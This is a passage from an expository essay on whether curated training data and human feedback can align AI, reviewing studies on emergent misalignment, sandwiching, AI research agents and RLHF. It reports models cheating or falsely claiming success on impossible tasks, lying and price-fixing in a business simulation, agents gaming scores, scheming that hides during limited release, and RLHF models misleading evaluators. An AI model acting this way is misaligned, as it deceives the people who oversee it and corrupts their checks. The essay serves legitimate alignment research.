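Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit lasted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on 270,000 preference pairs. Even when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Adding those documents only in the last 1% of training gave most of the benefit. Adding them also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

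These large effects support the idea that pretraining shapes the characters available to fine-tuning. They give less reason to hope that a small dataset is enough on its own, because more than two million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, did not bring the baseline close to the best model. Tice and colleagues note that those safety examples mostly covered misuse and toxic content, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking. A dataset that covered deception and power-seeking might have done much better.

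After fine-tuning, the model that had been trained on text about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline did. The researchers suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour early in training may make it easier to train away later, but they don't have a clear explanation.

The experiment had only one training run per condition, and the models were far behind the best current ones. A model wrote both sets of scenarios from texts about AI safety, so the scenarios without matching documents may still have resembled the scenarios with them. The main limitation in applying the results to hard-to-evaluate tasks is that these scenarios were easy to evaluate. Any reader can see that an AI system shouldn't secretly make its successor loyal to itself. Choosing the right action in such a scenario takes willingness but almost no skill, and the model only had to pick an option,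 not carry it out.

Good documents may also fail to distinguish an honest character from one that is pretending to be honest while it waits for a better opportunity to misbehave, since both could behave well throughout a story. Curators can make the pretender less probable by describing AI systems that pass up many safe opportunities to misbehave over many years. But this wouldn't make a pretender less probable if it misbehaves only in situations that no document describes.

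### Emergent misalignment

The most striking support for the second premise comes from datasets that selected an unwanted character. Marks and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

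The persona selection model offers an explanation for the less obvious connection between insecure code and taking over the world. A person who slips security flaws into someone else's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on the code makes the model more likely to treat the Assistant as malicious. A malicious character behaves badly on other subjects too. Training on incorrect answers to medical questions can have a similar effect.

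The explanation predicts that training on insecure code shouldn't cause broader misalignment if the user asks for that code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice. Researchers tested this by adding such a request to the training prompts, and it did prevent the broader misalignment. This method is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare the difference the request makes to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in a school play.

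Researchers have also found a feature in GPT-4o that largely controls the effect. It is more active in the misaligned versions of the model, and strengthening or weakening it makes the bad behaviour more or less common. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that fine-tuning moved the model towards characters it had already learned.

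So a dataset on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour across many others, much as the second premise says. If bad code can bring out a malicious character, good medical answers might bring out a conscientious one. But the model infers the character from the answers, and the curators may not realise what those imply. Marks and colleagues give the example of training a model to keep its instructions secret. It could say that it doesn't know what they are, or that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

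How much this should worry a curator depends on what kind of person would make the dataset's mistakes. No well-meaning doctor would recommend drinking bleach, so that advice would suggest malice or sarcasm, but a careful curator would remove it. A well-meaning doctor might write a common medical misconception, so it is little evidence that the Assistant is malicious, and it will more likely affect the model's beliefs than its motives.

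The risk is greater if curators choose from answers that a model wrote. Suppose they approve a piece of research without noticing that the model skipped a test and hid the omission. The dataset then contains an example of a character that hides its shortcuts. On tasks that people judge badly, such examples could accumulate without anyone intending to teach deception. Inoculation prompting wouldn't be easy to apply, since the curators would have to know which examples were deceptive.

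Removing misalignment afterwards may be difficult too. In an interview by Zershaaneh Qureshi, a researcher describes testing three remedies: mixing in good data, corrective fine-tuning, and prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the original misalignment often returned with certain prompts. Pretraining on good examples may not prevent emergent misalignment either. Tice and colleagues tested whether it does and report negative results.

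### Examples instead of rewards

Some supporters of training on good examples think it is also safer than reinforcement learning, in which models tend to learn to exploit a rater's blind spots. Training on a fixed dataset involves no rater to exploit. If 99% of its examples show good behaviour, a model that imitates them well should behave well about 99% of the time on similar prompts.

Developers could then build a reliable system out of fairly reliable parts. If five copies of a model each answer correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time. When the system fails, they could trace the failure to the data, correct the examples and train again. This would turn alignment into a problem of data curation, which developers have a lot of practice with.

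Some people doubt that imitating curated answers differs so much from rewarding answers that raters like. Imitation doesn't search for a rater's blind spots, but curators have blind spots too. If they choose answers they would have rated highly, training on those answers may produce much the same behaviour as rewarding them. A fixed dataset therefore probably has less of an advantage on tasks that people judge badly.

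The 99% figure depends on someone being able to count the bad examples. If people chose examples they liked, and they like answers that agree with them, the dataset will contain flattery that nobody counts as bad. The vote among copies has a similar weakness. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that share weights, training processes and data to make more correlated errors than human researchers do.

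Developers may also need reinforcement learning to get work better than any demonstrator's. That later training may change the character the dataset selected.

### An honest character can be mistaken

Even if a dataset selects an honest character, that character may not know the right answer. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The story's writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. A model can likewise portray a sincere, careful assistant and still get things wrong because its abilities are limited. Marks and colleagues expect the account to predict an assistant's intentions better than its success in carrying them out.

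Some of the resulting mistakes may look strange. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. An agent could make this mistake without intending any harm. A human researcher would be unlikely to make it, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

A more serious difficulty is that selecting a character may also select its beliefs. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to give the number of U.S. states as 38. Marks and colleagues explain that the training made the model more likely to place the Assistant in the 19th century. Such a character gives the answer that a person of that time would have believed, so it isn't lying, although the model almost certainly has the modern figure from pretraining.

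The same thing could happen with a dataset written by good doctors. Its answers point to an honest, careful person, but also to someone with a doctor's knowledge and misconceptions. If the model has learned of a drug interaction that no doctor has noticed, the character it plays may still sincerely call the combination safe, which would make that character an honest version of the human simulator.

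Marks and colleagues describe how a model could withhold information without playing a dishonest character. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob tells the truth when he says he doesn't know, but the user still doesn't get information that the model has.

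Curators could try to select a character with no such limits. The Pangolin experiment suggests that they might not need to demonstrate its behavior. They could instead train the model on descriptions of an assistant that uses everything it has learned, disagrees with experts when it has good reason to, and says how sure it is. Marks and colleagues recommend writing new kinds of AI character into the training data when the desired traits are rare in existing text. This may be the best hope for the selection argument on hard tasks, because people would need only to describe good work, not to produce it.

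However, anyone can hear whether Pangolin is speaking German. If an assistant disagrees with the experts, the experts can't easily tell whether it is drawing on better knowledge or playing the part of someone who has it. Pretraining data contains plenty of fiction about brilliant characters, written by authors who had to make them sound brilliant without being brilliant themselves.

The model's own standard of good work may have the same limits. Much of its training text about careful research describes work that other people approved of. A model with an honest character that checks a safety argument against that standard will miss a mistake that the whole field shares, just as a conscientious physicist in 1880 would have accepted the aether.

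### Behaviour on impossible tasks

The third premise is about effort, so the fairest evidence against it would come from tasks where an honest response takes little skill. Impossible coding tasks are close to that, because the assistant can't succeed but can say so. Yet in the developers' tests mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues, who cite these figures, note that such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder, which is the opposite of what the third premise requires.

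These figures are evidence against the claim that an assistant that behaves well on ordinary requests will also behave well on all others. They are weaker evidence about curated data, because other parts of the models' training may explain them. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks often rewards a model for passing tests, which may teach it to pass them by any means. A model trained only on honest examples might have admitted failure more often.

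That defence raises the possibility that some of a model's goals don't belong to its character. The researcher in Qureshi's interview thinks most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour happens through personas, but he suggests that cheating for reward may reflect some motivation that isn't fully part of the assistant's character.

Marks and colleagues consider a range of views on whether the model has aims of its own. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no such aims, and at the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, training might add a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even though none of the characters had that aim. Giving each character an honest disposition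 would not remove the model's tendency to choose characters that keep users engaged.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, one that the Assistant prefers and one that it strongly prefers to avoid. The model had to complete the user's message with the result of the toss. In one case it assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The pretrained version typically assigned about 50% to each. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced what the model wrote as the user, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles the matter.

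They expect that much more training after pretraining would give models more opportunity to develop goals outside any character. However, they did not find their account less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

A character can also behave differently when its role changes. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This fits the idea of a human-like character quite well, since people who are honest with their friends sometimes lie at work. But it gives some reason to doubt that honesty on the curators' examples will carry over to every task.

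Curators can respond by adding examples in which the assistant admits it can't do what the user asked, and this may well reduce cheating on impossible tasks. They know which tasks call for that admission because someone designed those tasks to be impossible. But when the task is to judge whether a new AI system is safe, they may not know whether the honest answer is a verdict or an admission that the evidence doesn't support one.

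## Testing a model when nobody can mark its answers

Curators rarely get a dataset right the first time. They train a model on it, mark the model's answers to a test, then add or correct examples where it did badly. Zhou and colleagues improved their LIMA model's conversations this way by adding 30 dialogues. This loop is the fourth condition that successful projects relied on, and it needs someone who can recognise a bad answer. If the people marking the test make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the examples, changes to the dataset may stop helping and can even make the model worse.

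### How repairs go wrong

Suppose a share *t* of a model's answers is right, and that the judges approve right answers with probability *u* and wrong answers with probability *v*. The model's score is then

$$\text{score} = t\,u + (1-t)\,v$$

The score tracks the truth only if *u* is well above *v*. If they are equal, every model gets the same score. Here are invented figures for three models that a team might compare.

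| Training data | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Dataset B | 90% | 70% | 90% | 72% |
| Dataset A after a repair | 70% | 90% | 80% | 87% |

Fine-tuning on dataset B has brought out knowledge that the judges lack. They reject 30% of the model's right answers because they believe a different answer, and they approve nearly all its mistakes because they would have made the same ones. The model is wrong a third as often as the one trained on dataset A, but the judges give both models the same score.

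The judges reject 28 of every 100 answers from each of these two models. With dataset A, 21 of those 28 are wrong, so correcting them mostly helps. With dataset B, 27 of the 28 are right, so nearly every correction would teach the model a mistake.

In the last row, the team has rewritten the answers it rejected, but the model has learned only what an approved answer looks like. It scores 15 points higher but is right only as often as before. Something similar happened with Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models. Raters liked the models' confident style, but it did not make the models more accurate.

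A few hundred test questions with known answers would be enough to distinguish these three models, but such questions are hard to find for a task that the available judges get wrong.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed a way to find them in her 2021 post. Many tasks are hard for one group of people and manageable for another, so researchers can let the first group supervise a model and use the second group to check the result. She called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. It has four steps:

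1. Choose a task that the model seems able to do better than the non-experts but not as well as the experts. For translation between English and French, the non-experts might know only English and have a dictionary, while the experts are bilingual.
2. Fine-tune the model on the experts' demonstrations and feedback, to see how well it can do with good supervision.
3. Have the non-experts train the model without the experts. They may use any aid they can devise, such as another model that explains technical terms.
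4. Compare the two results.

If the non-experts produce a version that does as well as the experts' version, their method has made up for what they didn't know. Cotra also suggested having people who can't code supervise a programming model, and people who know little economics or physics supervise a model that answers questions about those subjects. Christiano's proposed experiment on the tone of French sentences has much the same structure.

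Wentworth thought sandwiching was the most promising idea in the post, but he expected many readers to miss the difficult part, which is keeping the experts and any data from them out of training. Cotra agreed and said she should have stressed this more. Even a little expert help can invalidate the test. If a bilingual researcher picks the best of five training methods after glancing at the translations, the non-experts have had help that would be unavailable on a task without experts. On a strict reading, even the dictionary in Cotra's example is doubtful, since experts wrote it.

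Wentworth put the chance at 80% that nobody would solve the sandwich problem across subjects without major conceptual progress. He based his estimate on a comparison with a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner stands for the non-experts, the lawyer for the model, and an owner with legal training for the experts. Companies have faced this problem for centuries, and he thought they still had no good solution. In his experience, product designers who can't code likewise get worse results from an engineer than designers who can.

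One commenter replied that the owner might do just as well after studying the relevant law for a year. That is too much work for a single contract, but AI systems might be able to do the equivalent of a year's thinking cheaply. Cotra replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem, so it could still be anything from fairly easy to very hard. Wentworth's examples support her on one point, because they show that the expert usually does better but not that the gap is always large.

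### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and the experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, researchers improve the method and start again. They want a method that makes the inner loop succeed on the first attempt, so that people can eventually use it where there are no experts to check.

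Their first experiment was a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU's questions come mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants had five minutes per question, so even capable readers lacked the time to become experts on a story.

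The participants could chat with an assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. They could question it however they liked and restart the conversation if they suspected it was defending a false claim. They then chose an answer and said how confident they were.

A data-labelling company hired ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. On each task, one person did far better without the assistant than the others did and also beat the model, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. The researchers excluded these two because they did not count as non-experts for this study. The others' accuracy was as follows.

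| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people, weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

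People with the assistant did much better than either people or the model alone. On average, the assistant closed 55% of the gap between one person's accuracy and the experts' on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. Participants achieved this by cross-examining the model. On MMLU, they asked for specific facts before asking the whole question, or restarted the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story. They learned to trust the assistant's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

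This is encouraging for such a simple method, but the answers would still make a poor training set. A curator might keep only the answers that the four people were most sure of. Their combined confidence reached its 99% maximum on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY, 89 answers reached the maximum, and 88% of them were right. Some participants believed the assistant's plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

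Shared mistakes may be part of the reason. On MMLU, voting raised accuracy by 8.8 points when people worked alone but by only 2.6 points when they used the assistant, as you would expect if the assistant misled several of them on the same question. On QuALITY, however, voting helped much more with the assistant than without it. Neither difference is strong evidence, since there were four people and 100 questions.

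Bowman and colleagues list several ways their experiment departed from full sandwiching. They used answer keys instead of experts, and the participants talked to the model without training it. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked. People supervising a model on a truly hard task would have no such feedback and would have to decide for themselves when to trust their method. The participants may not have learned much from the feedback, though, since their accuracy with the assistant improved by only 0.7% from the first half of the questions to the second.

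### When there are no experts left

Sandwiching can show that non-experts have matched the experts, but not that anyone has surpassed them. The test therefore stops working once the model is better than everyone who could mark its answers.

Cotra expected this and argued that the methods might keep working after the test stops working. Suppose a method lets non-experts match experts in medicine, law and programming, and works for people at several levels of ability. If it never used the experts' knowledge, there is no particular reason for it to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This extrapolation is reasonable for small improvements in the model. It is weaker for large improvements, or for tasks that differ from all the tested ones in some important way, as judging the safety of a new AI system may.

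She also suggested some direct checks for a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could give analysts and ordinary people the best available aids, have each group train a version of the model, and see whether the two versions behave alike. If they do, the trainers' expertise no longer matters. But the two versions might both be wrong in the same way because both groups followed the same faulty aid.

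Another of her checks avoids this weakness by using hindsight. Researchers could train one version of the model on how the stocks performed over the following year and compare it with the version trained on people's judgments. Prices don't depend on what the judges believed, so a shared misconception would show up as a difference between the two versions.

Cotra thought it better for developers to use outcomes during research, to find out whether a method of supervision works. She did not want developers to depend on outcomes for long, because outcomes arrive late and a sufficiently capable AI system could tamper with the instruments that measure them.

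### Answers from research and proof

Research projects completed after a model's training cutoff can also supply answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through such a project, then comparing what it does next with what the human researchers did. They also suggest having non-experts work on already solved problems with an agent's help, to see which ways of dividing and reviewing the work lead to the correct result.

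Unlike sandwiching, such a test can include questions that experts got wrong at the time. But projects that get a clear answer are probably easier to judge than those that don't, so a method could do well on them and still fail on the rest.

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can mark the answers. A curator could train a model on proofs that pass, test it on new theorems and repair the dataset. As long as the formal statements are right, human error wouldn't affect the marks. But nobody has managed to write "this model is safe to deploy" as a theorem, and even with a proof about a simplified model, people would still have to judge how well the simplification fits.

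### Research marked by people who know the question

Much of the work that developers would like to hand over to AI can't be checked with an answer key or a proof assistant. The usual check is peer review, which is unreliable. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same set of papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

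Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried what they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. That paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas of language models and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access.

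The original authors rejected both results, giving the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and done all the engineering without help, and they had started from ideas much like the authors' own early ones. But they gave up these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and did not go back to them when the replacements failed too. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

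A reader who knew less about the question might well have accepted that conclusion. The agent had not hidden anything, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Both agents had also dropped more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The agent misjudged what the experiments implied, and this kind of judgement is also what makes safety research hard to evaluate.

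The agents also had AI reviewers, which are more relevant to a curator because a curator could run them on thousands of answers. An AI reviewer built into the system never accepted either paper and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. However, it usually returned a "weak reject" and listed the fatal flaws among minor ones, so the agents just added caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

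The experiment suggests that an AI reviewer might be able to mark research that most people can't, but it doesn't establish this, because both papers were bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that rejecting every paper would have worked just as well. To find out whether a reviewer can be trusted, researchers need to test it on both good and bad work, and know which is which.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers were also already known to doubt that AI will soon automate its own development. A rerun of the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, showed most of the same failures. More fundamentally, shadow evaluation needs people who have already answered the question. It can test an agent's judgement on recent research,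 but not the agent's verdict on a system that nobody understands yet.

### Ten failures that come with a score

The same model did much better where it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results. They could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

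Each failure had a specific definition, which determined what the tests counted against the model.

| Failure | What the tests penalised |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Carrying out a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
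| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine the content |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
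| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it doesn't know |

For every failure, the agents worked to improve scores on three to five benchmarks that approached it in different ways. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguised harmful requests with a string of adversarial text, a role-play or a rewording. Depending on the benchmark, a fixed rule marked the answer, a language model graded it, or the grade depended on the transcript of a longer interaction. For each benchmark *b*, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

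$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A method's result on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap it closes between the model's score before training and a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing only the easy cases.

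To check whether the improvement was real, Chen and colleagues then used another benchmark that the agents had never seen, and Petri, an automated audit that runs scenarios of one, three or five turns to provoke the behaviour. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark in all ten cases. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced the behaviour in almost all audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents improved scores on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so using several independent measures mattered.

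Human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts and was partly due to luck. The researchers running the study also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score.

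A smaller trial comes closest to a curator's work, since the agent could change only the training data. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and the model trained on them scored 65% on the audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

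The repair loop can work quickly with a small dataset and no human marking the answers. The result probably somewhat overstates the dataset's effect, because the agent had been improving its score on the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the early version already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues add that a result on ten failures is weak evidence of a model's overall alignment.

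The measures also relied on people who already knew what a bad answer looked like. A sycophancy test can detect when a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user because the test's writers know the correct answer. If the whole field shared the user's false belief, the test would count agreement as correct. Chen and colleagues chose failures that people can measure, and they warn that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

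Both studies used Opus 4.8 as the agent, so the model can't explain the difference in results. The scores explain it only partly, because writing a paper good enough for NeurIPS is harder than beating an untrained model, and Kirgis and colleagues allowed far fewer attempts. But their agents stopped improving largely because they misjudged how good their work was, and a reliable score would have helped with that.

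### Safety assessments and trial and error

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its mistakes in the end, as it did with the aether, but argue that assessing the safety of advanced AI is an exception. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned system that could cause catastrophic harm before anyone finds the mistake. They conclude that AI agents who help with such assessments have to be reliable the first time.

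In the plans they discuss, this has to go well repeatedly, because each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If every assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right would be

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The ten assessments would not be independent, because a sound method might make all ten correct, and a false assumption in an early one could carry over to later ones.

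One reply is that developers can practise on weaker models, which can't do catastrophic harm. Cotra gave this as a main reason for her proposal. She wanted researchers to encounter serious problems while models were too weak to be very dangerous and there was time to study them. She also thought small-scale treachery would probably appear before the full-blown kind, so researchers could learn from it. The August 2026 study gives this reply some support, since its methods worked on larger models than the ones the agents had used.

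Bowkis and colleagues concede that developers can test their methods on weaker models, but doubt that the results will hold for systems that surpass humans. Misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because their intentions appear in their reasoning or their deception is obvious. Testing on such models shows whether a method removes failures that people can see. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* makes the same point by comparing this kind of work to studying human medicine by experimenting only on lab mice.

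AI developers can first release a system to a small group under close supervision, just as drug developers move from mice to a few volunteers before giving a drug to the whole population. This would reveal many mistaken assessments before they did much damage. So Bowkis and colleagues overstate their case if they mean that safety assessment gets no useful feedback at all. Their argument is much stronger for scheming, because a scheming system has a reason to behave well during a limited release.

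The value of practising on weaker models therefore depends on whether dangerous failures develop gradually. Developers will see a model's first attempts at deception if they are clumsy, and can then test their remedies. But if a model becomes able to deceive and to recognise tests at the same time, developers may see no failures to practise on.

Chen and colleagues propose training a model on past generations of AI systems to predict each generation's failures from what developers knew about the previous one. The model's accuracy could provide some evidence of how often new failures had been foreseeable, but only for the failures that people eventually noticed.

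## Replacing the fixed dataset with feedback and assisted judgement

Instead of relying on a fixed dataset, developers can collect judgements on the model's own outputs, help people judge better, or let the model produce its own labels. The four conditions behind successful datasets apply to these alternatives too. People have to produce or at least recognise good outputs, their errors must not be systematic, what the model learns has to generalise, and someone has to be able to check the result.

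### Summaries that beat the human ones

RLHF relaxes the first condition, because people only have to recognise a good output. The classic demonstration is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the Reddit project that Cotra cited in her reply to Steiner. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned models to imitate short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then applied RLHF, using people's comparisons of about 65,000 pairs of summaries.

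A model trained only to imitate posters' summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to the posters' own in 43% of comparisons. A model a tenth of its size, trained with feedback, won 61% of comparisons. Part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, but the best feedback-trained model still won about 65% after a correction for length. Training with feedback therefore took models above the level of the demonstrators, after imitation alone had left them somewhat below it.

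This worked because people could recognise a good summary, though even that took effort. In an earlier project, labellers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their judgements. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Agreement doesn't prove that the labellers were right, but anyone can read a Reddit post and see what a summary leaves out.

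RLHF also helps with the third and fourth conditions. The model learns from text it wrote itself, so training covers the situations that its own mistakes lead to. People see fresh outputs as training goes on and can mark down new failures. The feedback-trained models also summarised news articles well without training on news. But RLHF does not help with the second condition, because the reward model learns whatever errors the raters share.

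### Why optimising for approval can hide errors

Reinforcement learning can make shared errors more harmful than imitation does. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the version it started from:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for output *y*, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises the average of *R* gives each output the probability

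$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y'\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. A weaker penalty shifts more probability to the highest-scoring outputs.

Suppose a model's answers are right 50% of the time, plainly wrong 40% of the time, and convincingly wrong 10% of the time. Evaluators approve an answer with probability *r*, which is 70% for right answers, 10% for plainly wrong ones, and 90% for convincingly wrong ones. They approve convincingly wrong answers most often because right answers sometimes contradict what they believe.

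| Training | Right | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all answers | 50% | 40% | 10% | 48% |
| Imitate only approved answers | 73% | 8% | 19% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 75% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.05 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 88% |

Approval rises with each row, but accuracy peaks when the model imitates a dataset of approved answers. Further training removes right answers along with obvious mistakes. A developer who looks only at approval would choose the last model instead of the most accurate one.

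This result depends heavily on the 90% figure. If evaluators approved convincing errors as often as right answers, strong optimisation would leave five right answers for every convincing error, making the model right 83% of the time. Evaluators would miss all of its remaining errors, but it would still be much more accurate than the model it started from. Optimising for approval lowers accuracy only when evaluators approve some wrong answers more often than right ones.

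### An experiment on misleading answers, and a rebuttal

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the stories, 35 people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge the code and could run it on tests they wrote.

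The researchers used two reward models for the stories, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly write a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
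|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators worked about as hard on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier models', spending about as much time and writing slightly more tests for the programs. On the stories, the trained model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. In programming, it wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, against 58% for the earlier model's program, but people recognized only the earlier program as wrong. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's errors misled people far less often.

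Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in that study's code. It cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The trained model could not learn to answer correctly, and in their rerun it gave the same letter about 98% of the time. On the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code.

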